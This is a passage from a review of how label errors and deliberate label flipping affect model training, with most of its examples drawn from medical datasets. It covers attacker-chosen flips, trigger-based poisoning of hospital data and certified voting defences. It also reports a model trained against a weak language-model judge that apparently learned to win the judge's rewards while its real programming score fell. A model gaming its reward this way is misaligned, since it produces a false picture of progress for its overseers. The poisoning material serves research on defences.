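| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

When 90% of the training answers were inactive errors, the remaining 80 correct answers were enough to improve the model greatly, but when 90% were active errors, the model ended up worse than before training. Between 30% and 70%, results for the two kinds of error differed by less than two points, so the kind of error mattered mainly at the extremes.

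Random errors seem to do less harm when they are redrawn during training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 programming problems, with a reward equal to the share of tests a program passed. Each time a problem came up, they reversed all the test results for that group of attempts with a set probability. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage, so a reversal rate of η multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2η, as symmetric label noise does. Compared with clean training, the score fell by less than one point at rates up to 20% and by 2.0 points at 30%. The estimates are imprecise because the test set had only 90 problems. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

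Errors made by an actual language model did more harm when that model was weak. Plesner and colleagues replaced the program that ran the tests with a language model, the judge, that predicted their results. The peak score was 0.704 when training with a small judge, 0.871 with a larger judge, and 0.900 with real tests. The small judge's rewards kept rising while the true score fell, which suggests that the model being trained was learning to get high rewards from the judge rather than to write working programs. Each judge was used in only one training run, and the two judges differed both in how often they were wrong and in the kinds of mistakes they made.

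### How much of the conflict these differences explain

Lv et al. and Plesner et al. may have found so little harm because their random errors did not repeatedly reward the same mistake. But the type of noise cannot explain why Zhu and Kang's results differ from those of Rahman et al., since both studies used fixed errors taken from a model's own mistakes. Both also tested Qwen maths models.

Much of that disagreement is about how to describe similar results. If Zhu and Kang's losses grew evenly between 10% and 100% noise, the loss at 30% would be about 3%. They regard losses at such noise rates as proof that no level of noise is safe, while Rahman and colleagues could reasonably call a 3% loss close to clean performance. By the same estimate, the loss at 70% noise would be about 7%, which is compatible with a large gain over the untrained model.

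The harm from wrong answers also depends on the base model and the task. The best evidence comes from Rahman and colleagues, who applied the same method for creating errors to different models and subjects and found different tolerances. Zhu and Kang's maths and database experiments differ in the model, the source of the errors and the training settings, so they can't show which of these made the database errors so harmful.

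A wrong answer in a medical record usually stays the same each time a model trains on it, and doctors' mistakes may well be ones that a model also tends to make. The small drops in performance caused by fresh random flips are therefore a poor guide to the effect of errors in clinical data. Comparing models trained on the original answers with models trained on corrected ones is more informative, and researchers have done this for both database queries and medical calculations.

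## Tests with flips chosen by an attacker

An attacker can choose the label flips that harm a model most, so deliberate flips show how much damage a given flip rate can do at worst. In a noise process, chance determines which examples are open to error.

### Theoretical limits

An attacker gains no advantage from choosing the labels if the examples are still picked at random. Suppose 30% of the examples in a two-class dataset are picked at random, and the attacker may flip or keep each of their labels. Compared with flipping all of them, each label the attacker keeps removes one disagreement between the perfect rule and the labels, and at most one for any other rule. Keeping a label therefore never reduces the perfect rule's lead over other rules. A learner that looks for the rule with the fewest disagreements needs no more data than it would under random flips, and learning stays possible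 at any selection rate below 50%.

The limit is far lower if the attacker can replace the chosen examples entirely, inputs as well as labels. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can then guarantee an error below ε once the corrupted share reaches

ε / (1 + ε).

The proof can be illustrated with a target error of 5% and a disease that has a common presentation in 95% of patients and a rare one in the other 5%. Two candidate rules agree about the common presentation but give opposite answers for the rare one. Out of 10,500 records, the attacker replaces 500 with forged records of the rare presentation, all with the wrong label. The 10,000 honest records include about 500 rare patients with the right label. The learner now has about 500 rare patients labelled "ill" and 500 labelled "healthy", and it would have the same data if the other rule were true. More records don't help, because the two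 numbers stay equal. Whichever rule the learner picks, it will be wrong about 5% of patients if the other rule is true. The 500 forged records are 4.8% of the total, so that is the limit for a target error of 5%. For a target error of 1%, the limit is 0.99%.

An attacker who can only flip labels, but can choose which ones, can do similar damage with fewer changes. Each flip removes a correct label and adds a wrong one, so in a dataset of 10,000 with 500 rare patients, 251 flips are enough to make the wrong label more common among those patients. Diochnos constructs a similar case, in which flipping just over a fraction ε/2 of the labels raises the error of a learner that minimises disagreement with its training labels to ε or more.

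| How the errors arise | Rate at which a 5% error is out of reach | Rate at which a 1% error is out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 50% | 50% |
| Chance picks the examples, the attacker sets their labels | 50% | 50% |
| Chance picks the examples, the attacker replaces inputs and labels | 4.8% | 0.99% |
| The attacker picks the examples and flips their labels | just over 2.5% | just over 0.5% |

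The 4.8% and 0.99% limits apply to every learner, but only on the least favourable data. On a dataset without a suitable group of rare cases, the same attacker might do much less harm.

### Chosen and random flips at the same rate

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) compared chosen and random label flips on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each training round, a simulated attacker controlled part of the data and flipped the labels that would most hinder the next training step. The comparison runs flipped the same number of labels at random. Averaged over six runs, the chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more, for both logistic regression and a small neural network. Altering only 5% of the labels could reduce accuracy or make training unstable.

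For the same total number of flips, the attacker often did more damage with access to more of the data, because there were more examples to choose from. Taking a median or trimmed mean of the contributions to each training step, which is meant to ignore outliers, did not remove the harm, since a real image with a wrong label doesn't stand out enough. But this attacker could see the whole model and choose new flips in every round, and somebody who alters hospital records once can do neither.

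Neural networks may also tolerate a few flips chosen by an attacker but lose accuracy as the rate rises. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports tests on 13,007 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7. With clean labels or 5% adversarial flips, ordinary neural networks did better than the proposed defence, a modified support vector machine, but the networks' accuracy fell significantly at higher rates.

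No type of model has proved reliably robust. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the MNIST labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 7.1 points and that of a random forest by only 0.8. A linear support vector machine also lost noticeably more accuracy than the forest. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) found that the support vector machine was more robust than the random forest on a different problem, where the forest's accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of flipped labels rose to about 60%.

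### BadLabel

*BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced a type of label noise designed to defeat robust training methods. Many of these methods treat labels that are hard for a network to fit as probably wrong. BadLabel chooses flips that largely remove the difference in difficulty between wrong and correct labels. In a small artificial example, its wrong labels formed clusters far from the true boundaries between classes, whereas symmetric noise scattered them.

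The researchers tested ordinary training and 11 robust methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average accuracy over the last ten epochs for three of those methods and for Robust DivideMix, the remedy they developed.

| Training method | 40% symmetric | 40% feature-dependent | 20% BadLabel | 40% BadLabel | 60% BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.8% | 74.1% | 75.3% | 55.7% | 35.7% |
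| DivideMix | 94.7% | 82.9% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 16.2% |
| ProMix | 96.9% | 91.0% | 94.6% | 44.1% | 21.3% |
| SOP | 95.5% | 82.9% | 82.6% | 61.9% | 36.5% |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.7% | 89.2% | 91.8% | 86.0% | 73.3% |

At 40% noise, ProMix had almost perfect accuracy when the noise was symmetric, but with BadLabel it did worse than ordinary training. Robust DivideMix did much better with BadLabel, but it was designed with that attack in mind, and an attacker who knew about Robust DivideMix might find other flips that defeat it.

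After ordinary training, final accuracy was only nine percentage points lower with 40% BadLabel than with 40% symmetric noise, because the network had memorised many of the wrong labels in both cases by the end. The gap was much wider at the best epoch, with 79.9% accuracy for symmetric noise and 58.8% for BadLabel. Stopping early helped much less with BadLabel because the network fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones. Clusters of wrong labels probably form a simple pattern of their own.

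The paper's claim that BadLabel degraded every method by a large margin holds at 40% noise but not at 20%, where ProMix scored only 2.7 points lower than with symmetric noise and another method, RoG, only 1.6 points lower. The experiments did not go below 20%, so they are not direct evidence about datasets with a few per cent of errors.

### A guarantee based on voting

Defences that work against one attack may fail against the next, so some researchers look for guarantees that hold against any choice of flips. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain one by voting:

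1. Sort the training examples by their features and deal them out into k separate parts. Labels play no role in this step, so flipping a label can't move an example to another part.
2. Train one model on the labels in each part.
3. For a new case, collect the k predictions and choose the class with the most votes.
4. Subtract the runner-up's votes from the winner's to get the lead.

Each label belongs to one part, so a flip can change at most one vote. A changed vote reduces the lead by at most two, since the winner may lose a vote to the runner-up. Therefore, r flips cannot overturn a lead of 2r + 1 votes.

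Suppose a hospital divides the records of 10,000 patients into 25 parts of 400 and trains one model on each. For a new patient, 18 models predict "ill" and seven predict "healthy". The lead is 11, or 2 × 5 + 1, so five flipped labels cannot reverse the prediction. At worst, they would make the vote 13 to 12, and a sixth could reverse it. Only the number of affected parts matters, so even 300 wrong labels could not reverse the prediction if they were confined to five parts. An attacker who can also alter features might move an example from one part to another and change two votes, so withstanding r such alterations requires a lead of at least 4r + 1.

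The guarantee also covers honest mistakes, which *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) treats as the special case of an adversary without a strategy. The guarantee doesn't require the original labels to be clean. If at most five of the hospital's recorded labels are wrong, correcting them would not change this patient's prediction, although the prediction could still be wrong for other reasons. But five labels are only 0.05% of the dataset, and even a unanimous vote of 25 would withstand at most 12 flips.

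More parts allow a stronger guarantee but leave each model with less data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with clean labels was only 70.2% with 50 parts and 44.5% with 1,000 when each model learned from its own part alone. Levine and Feizi reduced this cost by first learning useful features from all the images without their labels, which is safe if the attacker can change only labels. The table shows the results of this version:

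| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Flips withstood by half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 (0.8%) |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 (1.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 (0.05%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 (0.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 (0.8%) |

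For comparison, the networks that Baygorrea and Gomes trained on all of MNIST with clean labels reached 98.5%. The guarantee applies to each image separately, so an attacker might need different flips for each prediction they want to change.

Easy tasks allow far stronger guarantees. A specialised version for distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was guaranteed to stay the same even if an attacker flipped 5,952 of the 13,007 training labels (46%).

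The vote count also understates how many flips a prediction can withstand, because it assumes that a single flip can reverse any model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many flips each model can withstand. If reversing each of the hospital's 25 models took three flips, an attacker would need 18 to change six votes, so the prediction would withstand 17 flips instead of five. On CIFAR-10, this method with ten parts guaranteed the median image's prediction against up to 26.5% more flips than the vote count did with 1,000 parts. The exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks, and the guarantees for ordinary ones are looser.

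There may be little room for a fundamentally better defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task requires n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can withstand at most a number of altered examples proportional to N/n. Voting would then be within a constant factor of optimal, provided that the models use their data as efficiently as possible. For small datasets, this limit is low. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), smaller graphs could be split into so few parts that there was hardly any usable guarantee against even one altered label or link.

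### Attacks and concentrated errors in hospital data

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, argue that many hospital employees could poison training data, because radiology technicians, pathology staff and data analysts all add to it in their ordinary work. The researchers drew on 41 security studies to construct eight attack scenarios, but none of the scenarios is a documented incident. They estimate from expert judgement that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice an attack.

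They also conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough for an attack to succeed, however large the dataset is. The success rates they cite measure how often a model misbehaves when an input contains a trigger, such as a particular visual pattern, that the attacker planted in the training data. Clean scans don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to correct what the model learned about it. The finding therefore does not mean that 250 ordinary labelling errors would ruin a model trained on a million scans.

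Direct tests on medical data are scarce. *Adversarial Examples on XAI-Enabled DT for Smart Healthcare Systems* relabelled 25 two-year-olds as being at risk of a stroke, a number equal to 10% of the positive labels. Logistic regression and a support vector machine then performed slightly worse, and a random forest performed about the same. But the features that explanation tools ranked as most important changed, so a doctor relying on those explanations could be misled even though the scores looked normal. The study did not compare these flips with random ones, and it evaluated the models on the contaminated dataset, so wrong test labels may have affected the scores.

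Deliberate attacks on hospital labels are possible, but the evidence that they happen is weak. The worst-case result is more useful as a warning about honest errors, which can also be concentrated in one type of patient. If a clinic's doctors misread the same unusual presentation more often than not, they produce the pattern an attacker would choose. Honest errors are likely to do less harm per wrong label, because nobody is selecting them to do the most damage.

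Such damage can easily go unnoticed. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports that relabelling 48 trucks as cars, which changed only 0.5% of the training labels, made a vehicle-sound model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by at most about three points.

The effect is surprisingly large, since the 48 flips affected only about one truck in six, well below the 50% threshold for clear-cut cases. The model may have had too few trucks to learn from, or trucks may have been hard to tell from cars. The unchanged accuracy is also odd. If the model had recognised most trucks before the attack, overall accuracy should have dropped by nearly three points, unless the model improved on other vehicles.

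Voting could limit the effect of some concentrated errors if developers divided the data by doctor. Each doctor's records would all be in one part, so that doctor's mistakes, however many, could change only one model's vote. This would fail for a disease that only one doctor sees, because the other models would have no examples of it.

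## Field studies: how clinical label errors arise and how common they are

Most wrong labels in hospital data arise during routine work. Before a diagnosis reaches a dataset, a doctor decides whether to test for the disease, someone interprets the result and writes it down, and a clerk or program turns the text into a category. Each step adds its own errors, and different steps tend to mislabel different patients.

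### Patients whom nobody tested

Datasets usually label a patient without a diagnosis as healthy, whether a test came back negative or nobody ordered one. Staff may skip a test for reasons unrelated to the disease. In intensive care, for example, they might not check a sleeping patient's blood sugar overnight if they would first have to find an interpreter.

Doctors miss diagnoses more often in some groups than in others. *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Tjandra and Wiens, 2023) cites evidence that they miss cardiovascular disease more often in women than in men. Suppose that half of 10,000 patients are women, that 10% of each sex are ill, and that doctors miss 10% of the ill men and 30% of the ill women. The records then contain 200 wrong labels, only 2% of the total. But the recorded probability of disease is 0.9 times the true one for men and 0.7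 times for women. A model that learns the records well will predict 14% for a woman whose true risk is 20% and 14.4% for a man whose true risk is 16%, so it ranks him above her. If doctors had missed the same share of ill men and women, the ranking would not have changed.

The records can't show how many cases doctors missed. To find out, researchers would have to test a sample of patients whether or not anyone suspected the disease.

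### Readers who disagree

Even when a patient has had the right scan or biopsy, two experts may interpret it differently. Wei and colleagues reviewed studies that estimated variability within and between readers at 5% to 40%, depending on the specialty and the dataset. The causes include fatigue, distraction and differences in experience. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) list variation between readers and differences in how laboratories stain tissue among the problems that undermine labels in digital pathology.

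A disagreement rate is not an error rate. If two readers answer a yes/no question and each errs independently with probability e, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = 2e(1 − e).

Disagreement of 5% then implies that each reader is wrong 2.6% of the time, and disagreement of 40% implies 28%. These are minimum figures for readers who are usually right, because some cases are hard for everybody, and the disagreement rate doesn't include cases where both readers make the same mistake.

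*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) allows a comparison between people who labelled the images and people who labelled only the written reports. These are their labels for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, in the same 650 X-rays:

| Labels from | Present | Uncertain | Absent | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image reader | 122 | 33 | 495 | 0 |
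| Second image reader | 114 | 56 | 480 | 0 |
| Image readers, after resolving conflicts | 136 | 32 | 482 | 0 |
| First report reader | 92 | 3 | 100 | 455 |
| Second report reader | 93 | 6 | 120 | 431 |

The final image labels contain more effusions than either reader marked alone, so some conflicts must have been resolved by accepting an effusion that one reader had missed or doubted. A dataset labeled by only one reader would have kept those misses.

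### Findings that never reach the report

The two report readers in the table found about a third fewer effusions than the final image labels contain. They gave no label for roughly two thirds of the X-rays, presumably because the reports did not mention effusion. Software that reads reports has the same problem, and its developers usually count an unmentioned finding as absent.

This affects much of the research on chest X-rays. According to *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*, five of the large collections, each with 112,000 to 372,000 images, take their labels mainly from software that reads free-text reports.

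In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) checked labels from one of these collections, MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital. Radiologists re-read 2,160 X-ray studies, using all the available views and the report, and confirmed an enlarged heart in 1,080 of them. The dataset's labels recorded only 14 of those (1.3%), and also recorded an enlarged heart in two patients whose hearts the radiologists considered normal. The labels recorded more of the pleural effusions, about 22%.

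Of the 1,066 X-rays with missed heart enlargement, only 55 had reports that explicitly ruled it out. The other 1,011 reports did not mention it, and 979 of those X-rays were labeled "No Finding". The researchers attribute this to reporting habits, since a radiologist in an acute-care hospital may concentrate on the urgent question and leave out a stable or chronic condition. But some of the original radiologists may have judged a borderline heart to be normal, and the audit can't distinguish that from a deliberate omission.

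The figure of 1.3% probably makes the problem look worse than it is in the whole collection. Of the 2,160 studies, 1,998 were labeled "No Finding", so the sample contained few patients whose reports described any abnormality. It also left out portable X-rays and patients transferred to intensive care. Radiologists may mention an enlarged heart more often in sicker patients.

The paper also reports that nearly half of the "No Finding" X-rays showed an enlarged heart, but this is largely because the researchers matched every enlarged heart with a normal one, which made half the sample positive. If the 1,080 cases were all the enlarged hearts among the 14,200 examinations the team had relabelled, the share before matching was about 8%. An overall flip rate of about 8% would then be enough to erase almost every positive label.

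Reports do not always understate disease. Among the 650 X-rays, the report readers found seven and eight cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, while the final image labels contained four. These counts are too small to show a reliable difference, but reports could include cases that image labels miss, because the radiologist may know things about the patient that the image does not show.

The reports also contain mistakes. *RadCLARE*, a test of software that looks for errors in radiology reports, used 1,000 finalised reports in which two radiologists had found 506 errors. One report can contain several errors, and many of them would not change a diagnosis, so this does not mean that half the labels would be wrong.

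### Software that misreads the report

A doctor who orders an X-ray often names the disease they want to rule out. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report on a patient with a fever whose doctor wanted to check for pneumonia. The radiologist found no sign of it, but the labelling software recorded pneumonia. The report had mentioned the disease twice, once as the reason for the X-ray and once to rule it out.

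Rafferty and Rajan also asked two board-certified radiologists whether they agreed with the public labels of some images from MIMIC-CXR and from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The radiologists disagreed with a substantial share of the labels. A radiologist may reject a label because the report left out a finding or because the original radiologist judged the image differently, so these disagreements do not show how often the software was wrong.

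*Who labels best?* compared eight radiologists with a rule-based program at extracting findings from CT reports on pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The reference standard was the text of the reports, so the study measured the program's errors separately from any errors in the reports themselves. The program got 98.5% of all entries right because most entries were negative and easy to get right. Yet 17% of the findings it recorded were wrong, and it missed 22% of those in the reports. The program made most of its mistakes where the wording varied, such as in free-text additions to the standard template.

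The radiologists did better, but about 8% of the findings they recorded were wrong, and they missed about 8% of those they should have recorded. On 120 reports that several of them labelled, they agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.985. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. High agreement did not guarantee correct labels, because the shared reports may have been easier than the rest, or the radiologists may have made the same mistakes.

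Language models can read reports more accurately than older software. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* reports accuracies of 98.1% to 99.0% for GPT-4o on X-ray reports of the collarbone, elbow and thumb, but GPT-4o found only some of the cases that human readers had marked as uncertain. Even a program that reads reports perfectly will miss findings that the radiologist didn't mention, such as an enlarged heart.

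### Billing codes and changing definitions

Where there is no image, developers often rely on billing codes, prescriptions and laboratory results to decide who has a disease. These substitutes can produce both false positives and false negatives. A doctor may enter a code when ordering a test for a disease they only suspect, and a patient treated for something more urgent may leave hospital without a code for a chronic condition. Tjandra and Wiens note that such labelling rules tend to be less reliable for rarer conditions, such as dementia and drug-induced liver injury, than for common ones.

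The errors a validation study finds depend on which charts its reviewers read. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and that the billing records contain its code for 300 of them and for 50 patients without the disease. Reviewers who read only the charts with the code will find that 86% of the codes are correct, but they will miss the 200 patients who have the disease and no code. A random sample of all charts can reveal missed cases, but a sample of 200 charts would contain only about four. A study that reports a single percentage may therefore describe only the false positives.

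Definitions of disease also change. Suppose a hospital lowers the blood-sugar level at which it diagnoses diabetes, and 4% of its patients fall between the old and new cut-offs. If half the records date from before the change, 2% of all labels conflict with the new definition. But among the patients between the cut-offs, half are labelled "ill" and half "healthy". If there were even slightly more old records than new ones, a model that wasn't given the dates would learn the old definition for these patients, however much data it had.

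A label can also record something different from what a developer wants to detect. ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, uses the label "pneumothorax" both for patients with an acute collapsed lung and for patients who already have a drain in place (Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues, 2019, *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*). The label is a reasonable record of why the patient was in hospital, but it is misleading for a developer who wants to detect untreated cases, because a network can learn to recognize the drain.

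### Why clinical errors are seldom symmetric

Of the common sources of clinical error, only slips in data entry come close to symmetric noise.

| Source of the error | Patients most at risk of a wrong label | Nearest kind of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in data entry | Anybody | Symmetric |
| No test | Ill patients, more so in underdiagnosed groups | Class-dependent within a group, feature-dependent overall |
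| Readers disagree | Patients with ambiguous scans or tissue samples | Feature-dependent |
| Report omits a finding | Ill patients with mild, stable or secondary findings | Feature-dependent |
| Software misreads the report | Patients with unusual wording or a disease that the report rules out | Feature-dependent |
| Billing code stands in for the disease | Ill patients without a code, healthy patients under investigation | Class-dependent at best |
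| Definition changes | Patients between the old and new cut-offs | Feature-dependent |

Several of these sources produce more false negatives than false positives. Among equal numbers of enlarged and normal hearts, the MIMIC-CXR labels missed 1,066 of the enlarged hearts and wrongly marked two of the normal ones as enlarged. A positive label usually requires someone to take a step such as ordering a test or mentioning a finding, while a negative label is often the default.

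False positive labels can still do more damage when the disease is rare. ChestX-ray14 labels 227 of its 112,120 images as showing a hernia. If the labelling software wrongly found a hernia in one report per thousand, it would produce about 112 false labels, or about half of the 227.

Whether label noise looks class-dependent or feature-dependent often depends on how much a study measures. Most audits report only one sensitivity and one specificity, which makes the errors look class-dependent. Only a breakdown by severity, patient group or wording can show that the errors are concentrated in certain cases, and concentrated errors are the ones that can change what even the best possible classifier learns.

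### An input with its categories in reverse

A dataset can also contain correct values with wrong names. The Heart Disease data from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) are a standard benchmark, collected at four hospitals in the 1980s. One input is the type of chest pain, which the documentation lists as 1 for typical angina, 2 for atypical angina, 3 for other chest pain and 4 for no symptoms. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, 2026) showed that the codes run in the opposite order, from 1 for no chest pain to 4 for typical angina, so the documentation gives every patient the wrong category.

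A clue had been visible in the Cleveland data, where 73% of the patients the documentation describes as having no symptoms had coronary artery disease, compared with 30% of those with "typical angina". Cardiologists would expect the reverse.

Pattabhi checked the Cleveland data against the original study from the 1980s, which gave the percentage of patients with each kind of pain by sex and disease status. None of the 16 percentages matched the data under the documented order, but 15 matched when the order was reversed. For the other three hospitals, older files record whether the pain was behind the breastbone, came on with exertion and eased with rest, the three features that define typical angina. Between 93% and 96% of patients with code 4 had all three. The wrong names were already in use by 1990, and popular copies on the dataset-sharing site Kaggle still have them.

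Conventional models hardly changed when Pattabhi corrected the names. The arithmetic of logistic regression shows why. If k is the stored code, the correct order is 5 − k. The original study gave chest pain a coefficient of −1.10, and

−1.10 × (5 − k) = −5.5 + 1.10k.

A model trained on the stored codes therefore learns a coefficient of +1.10 and a constant that is 5.5 lower, and each patient's prediction is unchanged. Logistic regression had the same AUC under both orders, and the AUCs of random forests and gradient boosting changed by at most 0.002.

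Language models that receive the category names as text are another matter, because they rely on what they already know about angina. Pattabhi asked three small open-weight models, without any training on the dataset, whether each of the 303 Cleveland patients had coronary artery disease. When the models knew only a patient's age, sex and type of chest pain, their AUCs were:

| Model | Documented names | No information on chest pain | Corrected names |
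|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.458 | 0.637 | 0.789 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.542 | 0.626 | 0.779 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.673 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

Two of the models did worse with the wrong names than with no information about chest pain. The effect was much smaller when the models received all 13 inputs, where correcting the names raised the AUC by 0.077 for Llama, 0.016 for Qwen and 0.002 for Phi. Larger models might react differently, since they could rely more on medical knowledge or detect the error.

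The error also misled people. Pattabhi drew a random sample of 150 search results for papers that used an explanation tool on these data and mentioned patients without symptoms. Of the 124 papers he could read, 32 stated whether some type of chest pain raised or lowered the risk. Of these, 25 got the direction wrong, 22 of them because of the documentation. Nine of those 22 offered a medical explanation for the false result. None of the 124 papers pointed out the reversal. Claude, Anthropic's language model, first classified the papers, and Pattabhi's own later classification agreed with it for 42 of 50.

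The wrong names affected every patient but did not reduce the accuracy of conventional models, because the error was perfectly consistent and a model can learn any consistent code from its training data. A few per cent of inconsistent errors can do more harm, since they obscure the differences between patients. But the explanations were backwards, and this could not be detected from the models' good accuracy.

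### Datasets with no known patients behind them

Every error rate in this area comes from comparing labels with something more reliable, such as a second reading or a patient's chart. For some popular datasets no such comparison is possible. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) assessed two large Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, using nine items on the origin of data from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models. They found no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected, and could not verify that either dataset was authentic. QUT (2026), the lead author's Australian university, reports the score as zero out of nine.

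Gibson and colleagues nevertheless found 125 studies that had built prediction models on these data. They found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. A medical device patent cited one of the models, and 86 review articles cited the models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations.

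Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) describes data that look suspicious because they contain thousands of duplicate patients and very few missing values, which is unusual for real medical records. Duplicates can also inflate a model's score, because if copies of one patient end up in both the training set and the test set, the model can get the test case right by memorising its label, even if the label is wrong. Kaggle defended the use of synthetic data on its site but described such datasets as unsuitable for medical decisions. If the patients are invented, their labels have no true values, so a flip rate is meaningless.

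A third Kaggle dataset shows how wrong unchecked labels can be. Its photographs supposedly showed people who had had a stroke, but many showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial nerve disorder that also makes one side of the face droop, and some showed film stars. A network trained on them could learn to tell drooping faces from normal ones and score well on test photographs from the same source, but it would not have learned to tell a stroke from Bell's palsy, which is what patients need. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026), *Scientific Reports* in June retracted a stroke-detection paper based on such images. Kaggle removed the photographs only after a dental journal complained about copyright, although a statistician had reported their scientific faults months earlier.

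Gibson and colleagues chose the two tabular datasets because they were popular and lacked documentation, so the study does not show how common such data are in medical research. They are planning a wider audit of 100 Kaggle datasets.

### When no single label is true

A biopsy can often settle a disagreement about a scan, but no test can settle some other disagreements, because the diagnosis is itself a judgement. For example, radiologists commonly call a heart enlarged if it is more than half as wide as the chest. If a patient's heart is almost exactly at that limit, a slightly different measurement changes the diagnosis, and neither diagnosis is a mistake in the way that a typing error is.

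In such cases the disagreement is useful information. Suppose six out of ten radiologists would call a certain kind of heart enlarged. If a dataset records the majority opinion, all these hearts are labeled "enlarged", and a model trained on it learns to give that label a probability close to 100%. If each label instead comes from one randomly chosen radiologist, about 40% of the labels contradict the majority, but a model trained on enough similar X-rays learns a probability of about 60%, which reflects the radiologists' doubt. Majority labels look cleaner, and a model needs fewer examples to learn from them, but they discard this doubt. The 60% describes how often a radiologist would call the heart enlarged, not how likely the patient is to have heart failure.

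Many datasets allow a third answer, "uncertain", but Rafferty and Rajan found no consensus on how to handle it. CheXpert keeps uncertain findings as a separate category, while ChestX-ray14 often forces them into yes or no. The choice can change which labeller appears more inclined to find disease. Of the two people who labelled the 650 X-rays, the first found more definite effusions (122 to 114), but the second found more if uncertain cases count as positive (170 to 155).

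For the models trained on GPT-4o's labels, including or excluding uncertain cases made no significant difference to AUC. This is weak evidence that uncertainty in the labels can be ignored, because GPT-4o had missed many of the uncertain cases and some of the findings were rare. The main problem with forcing a yes-or-no label is that the model may learn to make confident predictions where experts disagree, and AUC is also unlikely to show this.

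## Experiments that flip labels in clinical data

The claim that a 2% label error rate is enough to harm a medical model comes from an experiment on chest X-rays. Wei and colleagues repeat it in their review as evidence that label noise has a remarkable impact. In later experiments on X-rays, CT scans, tumour samples and patient records, the error rate needed to cause harm ranged from about 3% to more than 30%.

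### Where the 2% figure comes from

In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) collected 15,783 chest X-rays (7,103 normal and 8,680 abnormal) from two South Korean hospitals. A chest radiologist with more than 20 years of experience checked each X-ray against the patient's nearest CT scan. The researchers then drew samples of the same size and composition from two public collections, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, whose labels come from software that reads radiology reports.

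On each of the three datasets, they trained a 121-layer network from scratch to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones. They flipped between 0% and 32% of the training labels at random and left the test labels unchanged. The table shows how much AUC each network lost compared with the one trained without added flips. A minus sign means the AUC was higher with the flips. The P value, in brackets, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the flips had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

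| Labels flipped | CT-confirmed X-rays | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.080 (0.08) | −0.012 (0.74) | −0.005 (0.91) |
| 2% | 0.097 (0.04) | −0.020 (0.58) | 0.003 (0.99) |
| 4% | 0.107 (0.02) | −0.041 (0.24) | 0.005 (0.90) |
| 8% | 0.118 (0.007) | 0.031 (0.37) | 0.048 (0.86) |
| 16% | 0.197 (<0.001) | 0.014 (0.68) | 0.022 (0.94) |
| 32% | 0.176 (<0.001) | 0.111 (<0.001) | 0.028 (<0.001) |

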